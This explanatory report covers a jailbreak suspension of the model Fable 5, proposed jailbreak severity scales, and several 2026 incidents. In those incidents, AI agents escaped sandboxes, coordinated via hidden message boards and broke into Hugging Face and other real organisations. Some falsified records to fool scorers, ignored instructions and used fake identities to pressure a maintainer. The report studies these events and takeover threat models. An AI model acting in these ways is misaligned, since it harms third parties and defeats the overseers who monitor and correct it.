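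Anthropic has some support. It says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and the government then lifted the controls. It also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI had thought so on June 12, the suspension would be hard to justify. But this is Anthropic's report of CAISI's opinion, and the safeguards could be strong even if this particular jailbreak was harmful. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but its search did not concern the Amazon technique.

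Sources disagree about how to describe the model's behavior. Anthropic called it "routine defensive cybersecurity work", while DeepLearning.AI wrote that the Amazon researchers had obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board, as the article discloses. Both descriptions can be accurate, since defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing.

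A policy Anthropic published in July makes its description harder to accept in full. The policy lists the security tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should block. It rates finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other models or tools can already find it, and as high-risk if they can't. It also rates developing exploits as high-risk, and Anthropic writes that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The one piece of exploit code in Amazon's report therefore looks like something Anthropic wants its classifiers to stop, even though it may have been only a simple demonstration. Anthropic's comparison may well show that this failure did little damage, but the safeguard did fail.

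### Why the baseline matters

Anthropic's defense depends on the principle that a jailbreak is only as dangerous as the uplift it gives. In the earlier formula, a jailbreak that gives no uplift (u = 1) can't raise the number of catastrophes, even if everyone knows about it.

Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attacker who jailbreaks a model to flood a website with traffic until it crashes. The attacker gains little, because black-market services already sell such attacks. The jailbreak would matter more if the model could run a better attack than those services do.

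Comparing a jailbroken model with other available models can understate the harm when several are equally capable. Suppose only two companies' models can plan a certain devastating attack, and attackers can jailbreak both. Each company could truthfully report that its own failure made no difference, because attackers could use the other model, even though the two failures together gave attackers a new capability. Raters can avoid this mistake by comparing a jailbroken model only with what other tools can do without a jailbreak. They would still have to decide how to treat models with minimal safeguards, since attackers really can use them.

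### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic wrote that, in June, developers had no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. In the post announcing Fable 5's return, it said it was drafting a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and suggested four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it.

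In July, Anthropic turned these into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. According to SecurityBrief UK, raters add up the four scores to get a provisional level. If the jailbreak adds no ability, they stop and rate it CJS-0.

Raters can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, because a single answer is so dangerous that it matters regardless of how it was obtained, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or because the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon. This rule favors caution, since a company that wants to play down a finding can't use its discretion to lower the score.

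Under Anthropic's definition of added ability, raters consider whether a jailbreak is useful to experts and not only to novices, and they give the highest score to help that matches or significantly speeds up expert work. That makes sense if the worry is a spy agency getting a better tool. But a jailbreak that lets thousands of beginners do what an ordinary professional can already do might score low on this measure and still cause a great deal of harm.

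*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws. CVSS lets a buyer and a software company discuss a flaw without first agreeing on what "serious" means, but Anthropic and the government had no equivalent for jailbreaks in June.

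### The Frontier Model Forum's draft

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that it helped write the draft. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

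Raters score a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four components. Capability gain and capability scope measure how severe it is, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it.

| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing models or tools do the job as well | The jailbroken model attacks about as well as one with no safeguards |
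| Capability scope | Works for one action or target, with no way to adapt it | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model throughout | A novice can set off an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

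Raters combine the scores into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling, which keeps the rating up when the gain is large and down when it is small. If raters simply added the scores, a well-known trick that any novice could use for many kinds of attack, but that adds nothing to existing tools, would total 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. A jailbreak that gives a patient expert all the abilities of an unguarded model, but for only one kind of attack, would total 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3, although it is clearly the more worrying of the two.

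The baseline changes over time, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example, so a jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain this year may score 0 in 2028. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still be harmful, and that developers should deal with it through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

Other scales rate how badly the safeguards failed, whereas the Forum's rates how much the failure helps an attacker. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, for example, gives a score out of 10 that rises with the share of AI companies and models a technique works on, how many subjects it covers, and how closely the answers match what the attacker wanted. The formula in its worked example has no term for what the answers add to existing tools. A technique that works on every company's models earns 4 of the 10 points for that alone. Developers need both kinds of rating to decide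 what to repair.

### Scoring the Amazon jailbreak

The scores below are this report's own rough estimates for the Amazon jailbreak on the Forum's scale, based on public facts. The scores for ease of deployment and discovery are the least certain.

| Component | If Anthropic's comparison is right | If no other model could do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
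| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 1 |

Scope gets 1 because the technique was used to find several vulnerabilities and produce one exploit. That makes it more than a trick for a single target, but those tasks are closely related, and nobody has reported that it worked for something unrelated, such as writing spyware. Deployment gets 1 because professionals used it and Anthropic doesn't say how much steering the model needed. Discovery gets 1 because Amazon's researchers found it within days but had plenty of money and computers behind them. Those scores would be higher if a novice could have used the technique or if someone had posted it online.

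The columns differ only in the score for capability gain. In the left column it is 0, so the ceiling puts the jailbreak at the bottom of the scale whatever the other scores are, which is CJS-0 in Anthropic's July draft. The right column assumes that Fable 5 found flaws that nothing else could find. A score of 2 seems fair there because the report showed a real advantage for attackers but not everything an unguarded Mythos-class model can do. The rating would then be somewhere in the middle, though under the July draft raters could raise it if any of the flaws were critical and in widely used software.

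The same jailbreak can therefore be trivial or fairly serious depending on a fact about other companies' models that officials probably didn't know on June 12. Their decision makes more sense given that uncertainty. Suppose each level of severity is five times as bad as the one below, so that low counts as 1, medium as 5, high as 25 and critical as 125. If the technique had a 90 percent chance of being low and a 10 percent chance of being critical, its expected severity was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 125, or about 13. That is between medium and high, even though the jailbreak was most likely minor.

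This argument justifies a short suspension better than a long one. Testing eight other models on the vulnerabilities in one report should take days. Most of the uncertainty was gone once outsiders had checked the result, yet the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for 18 days. The remaining time may have gone to building and testing the new classifier, or to negotiating over future releases. But the suspension also did harm, because it took the model away from defenders who were using it to find and fix flaws.

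### Which side the scale takes

The Forum's framework reflects concerns from both sides of the dispute. Raters can call a jailbreak critical before anyone has used it, as people who make the worst-case argument would want. They also give the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing, however embarrassing it is, which addresses skeptics' long-standing complaint that researchers treat every bypass as a disaster.

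The framework fits the capability reply best. The same technique would score 0 on a weak model and could score 3 on a strong one, so many harmless jailbreaks in earlier years wouldn't lower the rating of a new one. Of the terms in the earlier formula, raters estimate u and, roughly, b. They leave out N, the number of people who want to cause mass harm, and p, their chance of success without AI, although the argument from limited harm depends heavily on both.

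Software security teams use CVSS to rate how bad a flaw could be, but many flaws with high scores are never used in an attack. Teams therefore also consult the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which uses data on past attacks to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. An equivalent for jailbreaks would require many more reports of real misuse than developers now publish. Microsoft, another founding member of the Forum, comes closer to the skeptics' view. Kumari reports that it recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorized access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

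People who worry about worst cases can also object that even a minor jailbreak may reveal a gap in the classifier, and the next person to use that gap may ask for something much worse. The scope score captures some of this risk, but raters can only score what somebody has tried. Amazon's researchers had found one way through within three days, and Anthropic could not have learned from a rating of zero how many others there were.

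Both drafts also cover only cyberattacks. A biological version would be much harder to use, because raters would need to know how much a model adds to what a novice or a scientist can already do in a laboratory. Even the trial with 153 novices left this uncertain for mid-2025 models. Raters who can't measure the baseline might have to assume the worst, roughly as developers do when they activate stronger protections as a precaution.

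Even for hacking, neither draft includes a rating at which officials should take a model offline, though Anthropic has promised an immediate response to the most severe jailbreaks. DeepLearning.AI doubts that governments should intervene in releases at all, but argues that if they do, companies need a predictable process and standards known in advance.

Some of that process now happens before release. The government required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. Anthropic has promised government testers early access to its models and their safeguards for independent testing. Those testers would be well placed to measure what weaker models can do with the same vulnerabilities. If they don't, the score that decides the rating will come from the developer of the jailbroken model, as it did in June.

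## Incidents with no human attacker: whether the record carries over to misaligned AI

In July 2026, less than two weeks after the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had jailbroken the agents or told them to attack Hugging Face.

People also make worst-case arguments about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, from a crude shortcut on one task to a lasting goal of their own. Optimists could reply that people gave similar warnings about jailbreaks, and the catastrophe hasn't happened.

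### Why the record might carry over

Companies have given hundreds of millions of people access to models with known weaknesses, including some unrelated to jailbreaks. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Yet society has coped, arguably because other protections surround the models and several things must fail at once for a bad output to lead to disaster. A misaligned model would still need access to important systems, money or equipment, and enough time to act before anyone noticed.

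Institutions also adapt. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several banks reacted to the Hugging Face attack by limiting how long their agents can work and denying them access to passwords. They did this before any bank had suffered such an incident.

How much of the record carries over depends on why human misuse has done so little harm. If attackers failed because a chatbot can't grow cells or buy chemicals for them, a misaligned model would face the same obstacle. But if the harm was small because hardly anyone wanted to kill on a large scale, the record is evidence only about people and doesn't carry over to models.

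### Why it might not

Few people want a catastrophe, but a flaw in a model's aims would be present in every copy. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful in one task out of a million. A developer who tested it on 10,000 tasks would have a 1 percent chance of seeing an attempt. If the public then gave the model 100 million tasks a day, it would make about 100 attempts a day. N in the earlier formula would grow as people used the model more.

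Identical copies also help developers, because a developer that finds a flaw in a hosted model can correct all the copies at once, which is not possible with human terrorists.

A misaligned model would also search for weak points itself. Several protections in a row work well against accidents because unrelated failures rarely coincide, but they work less well against a model that looks for gaps, especially if many copies share what they find. Suppose 700 agents each have a 1 percent chance of getting past each of two barriers. If they work separately, the chance that at least one gets past both is about 7 percent. If the first agent past a barrier can let the others through, the chance is 99.8 percent.

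A model that was hiding its aims might also behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, in which case a record without incidents would be no evidence of safety. But no period without incidents, however long, could disprove this possibility, so observed behavior is a better basis for the argument.

### What jailbreaks show about a model's aims

Some people take the persistence of jailbreaks as a sign that models never absorbed the simple rule against helping people do serious harm. Human writing is full of that rule, and developers have trained models to follow it for years. If capable models picked up human values more or less by default, as some optimists expect, they should have picked up this one. Yet people have gotten past it by translating a request into Zulu or putting it in the past tense, and when developers blocked one trick, another soon worked. This suggests that training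 gave the models narrow habits that match the rule only in familiar situations. Researchers call this kind of hidden mismatch inner misalignment, and it could affect any other value that developers try to teach.

One reply is that the models are gullible, not bad. Many jailbreaks use a story in which helping would be right, such as one about a driver who has lost the keys and must get a relative to the hospital. A decent person who believed it might help too. This explains some jailbreaks, but not those that just translate the request, since asking for a nerve agent is as obviously harmful in Zulu as in English.

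Others reply that a language model can play many characters, and that a jailbreak often replaces the helpful assistant with a character that will do anything. The assistant may have learned the rule even if the jailbroken model breaks it. But developers release the whole model, so this is reassuring only if the assistant is very hard to displace.

The argument's main limitation is that failing to follow a rule is different from having a rival goal. A jailbroken model that explains how to make a weapon is doing what the user wants. Jailbreaks are therefore good evidence that training doesn't make models follow simple rules reliably in unfamiliar situations, but weak evidence that a model would ever plan against people. To learn about that, we need cases in which nobody was trying to trick the model.

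### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

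OpenAI (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software service, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine the records over six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

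The agents used previously unknown flaws to reach the internet, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, copied four private code repositories, and took passwords and a limited amount of internal data. They went from one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. On July 19, agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says that its customers' data was not affected.

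The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had gotten them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's technical report describes a search for solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its scorer did not check how the agents had gotten their answers, so they gained nothing.

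The harm in this case required more than one failure. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to the test and decided not to stop the test. The agents' activity crashed the shared service on July 4. OpenAI removed the message board while repairing the service and resumed testing on July 7, and by the next day agents had built a new board. The company did not link its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

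Some agents recognized they were breaking the rules. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. This fits the claim that models can know a rule without reliably following it, and in this case nobody had disguised a request.

### Anthropic's three breaches and AISI's ten runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these tests, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

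In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It obtained passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four, the model eventually recognized that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's passwords to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026.

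An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations when it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* mentions a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information.

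Anthropic considers these events closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no evidence that a model had pursued a goal of its own. That is a fair description of the model that stopped. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because Opus 4.7 continued after it no longer held the false belief, although in two runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a similar problem that AISI had between July 25 and 28. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. The agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations across 10 of 122 runs. These actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

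In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts that later agents found and reused. AISI has found no real-world harm from these incidents, but writes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

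AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it look impossible to complete the task without going out of bounds. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

### What the incidents add to the test

These incidents weaken the most comforting reason to expect the record of limited harm from jailbreaks to carry over to misaligned AI. A shortage of malicious people may have kept catastrophes rare, but it doesn't protect anyone from agents that break into a company to finish an assignment. The agents at OpenAI also searched for gaps and shared what they found, as we would expect if the record doesn't carry over, so one agent's discovery became available to hundreds.

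These incidents also show what a model without its usual safeguards can do to a real company, which tests on simulated networks can't show. This matters for human misuse too, because criminals already run agents and could try the same thing on purpose once open-weight models are equally capable. OpenAI expects that to happen soon.

The incidents show nothing about how hard models are to jailbreak, and little about how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround its public products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside a test's scope. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI produced both results itself, when it already knew what to look for. But AISI also saw no clear sign of similar behavior outside tests.

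Observers disagree about what the agents were trying to do. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls their conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, the agents were overzealous in doing their tasks.

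Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, finds the incident much more alarming. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she feels that it is more than halfway from the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which newer models could then join and help conceal.

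Cotra's strongest evidence is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which doesn't fit the picture of a genie fixated on one wish. Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Cotra acknowledges that they made little effort to hide from people. The evidence therefore shows cooperation beyond a single task, but not a goal that would outlast the test.

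Publicly available agents have misbehaved too, with much smaller consequences. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that two of xAI's agents tried 31 times in five days to get into a security company's email and other accounts, but got no data. They did this even after one agent's owner had told it four times not to act by itself.

Such failures may be fairly common. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) covers a lawsuit in which the state alleges that this happened at least 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegation. If it is true, misaligned AI has already produced many failures to learn from, which biological attacks have not. The lesson so far is mixed. Anthropic's newest model was the one that stopped, but AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra launched unauthorized attacks in simulations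 more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

None of the known incidents came close to a catastrophe. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that some people suspected AI when outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November, but investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults. The same article quotes a September warning from Dario Amodei that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the whole internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast has a deadline of September 2027, unlike the fear of a model that hides until it is ready.
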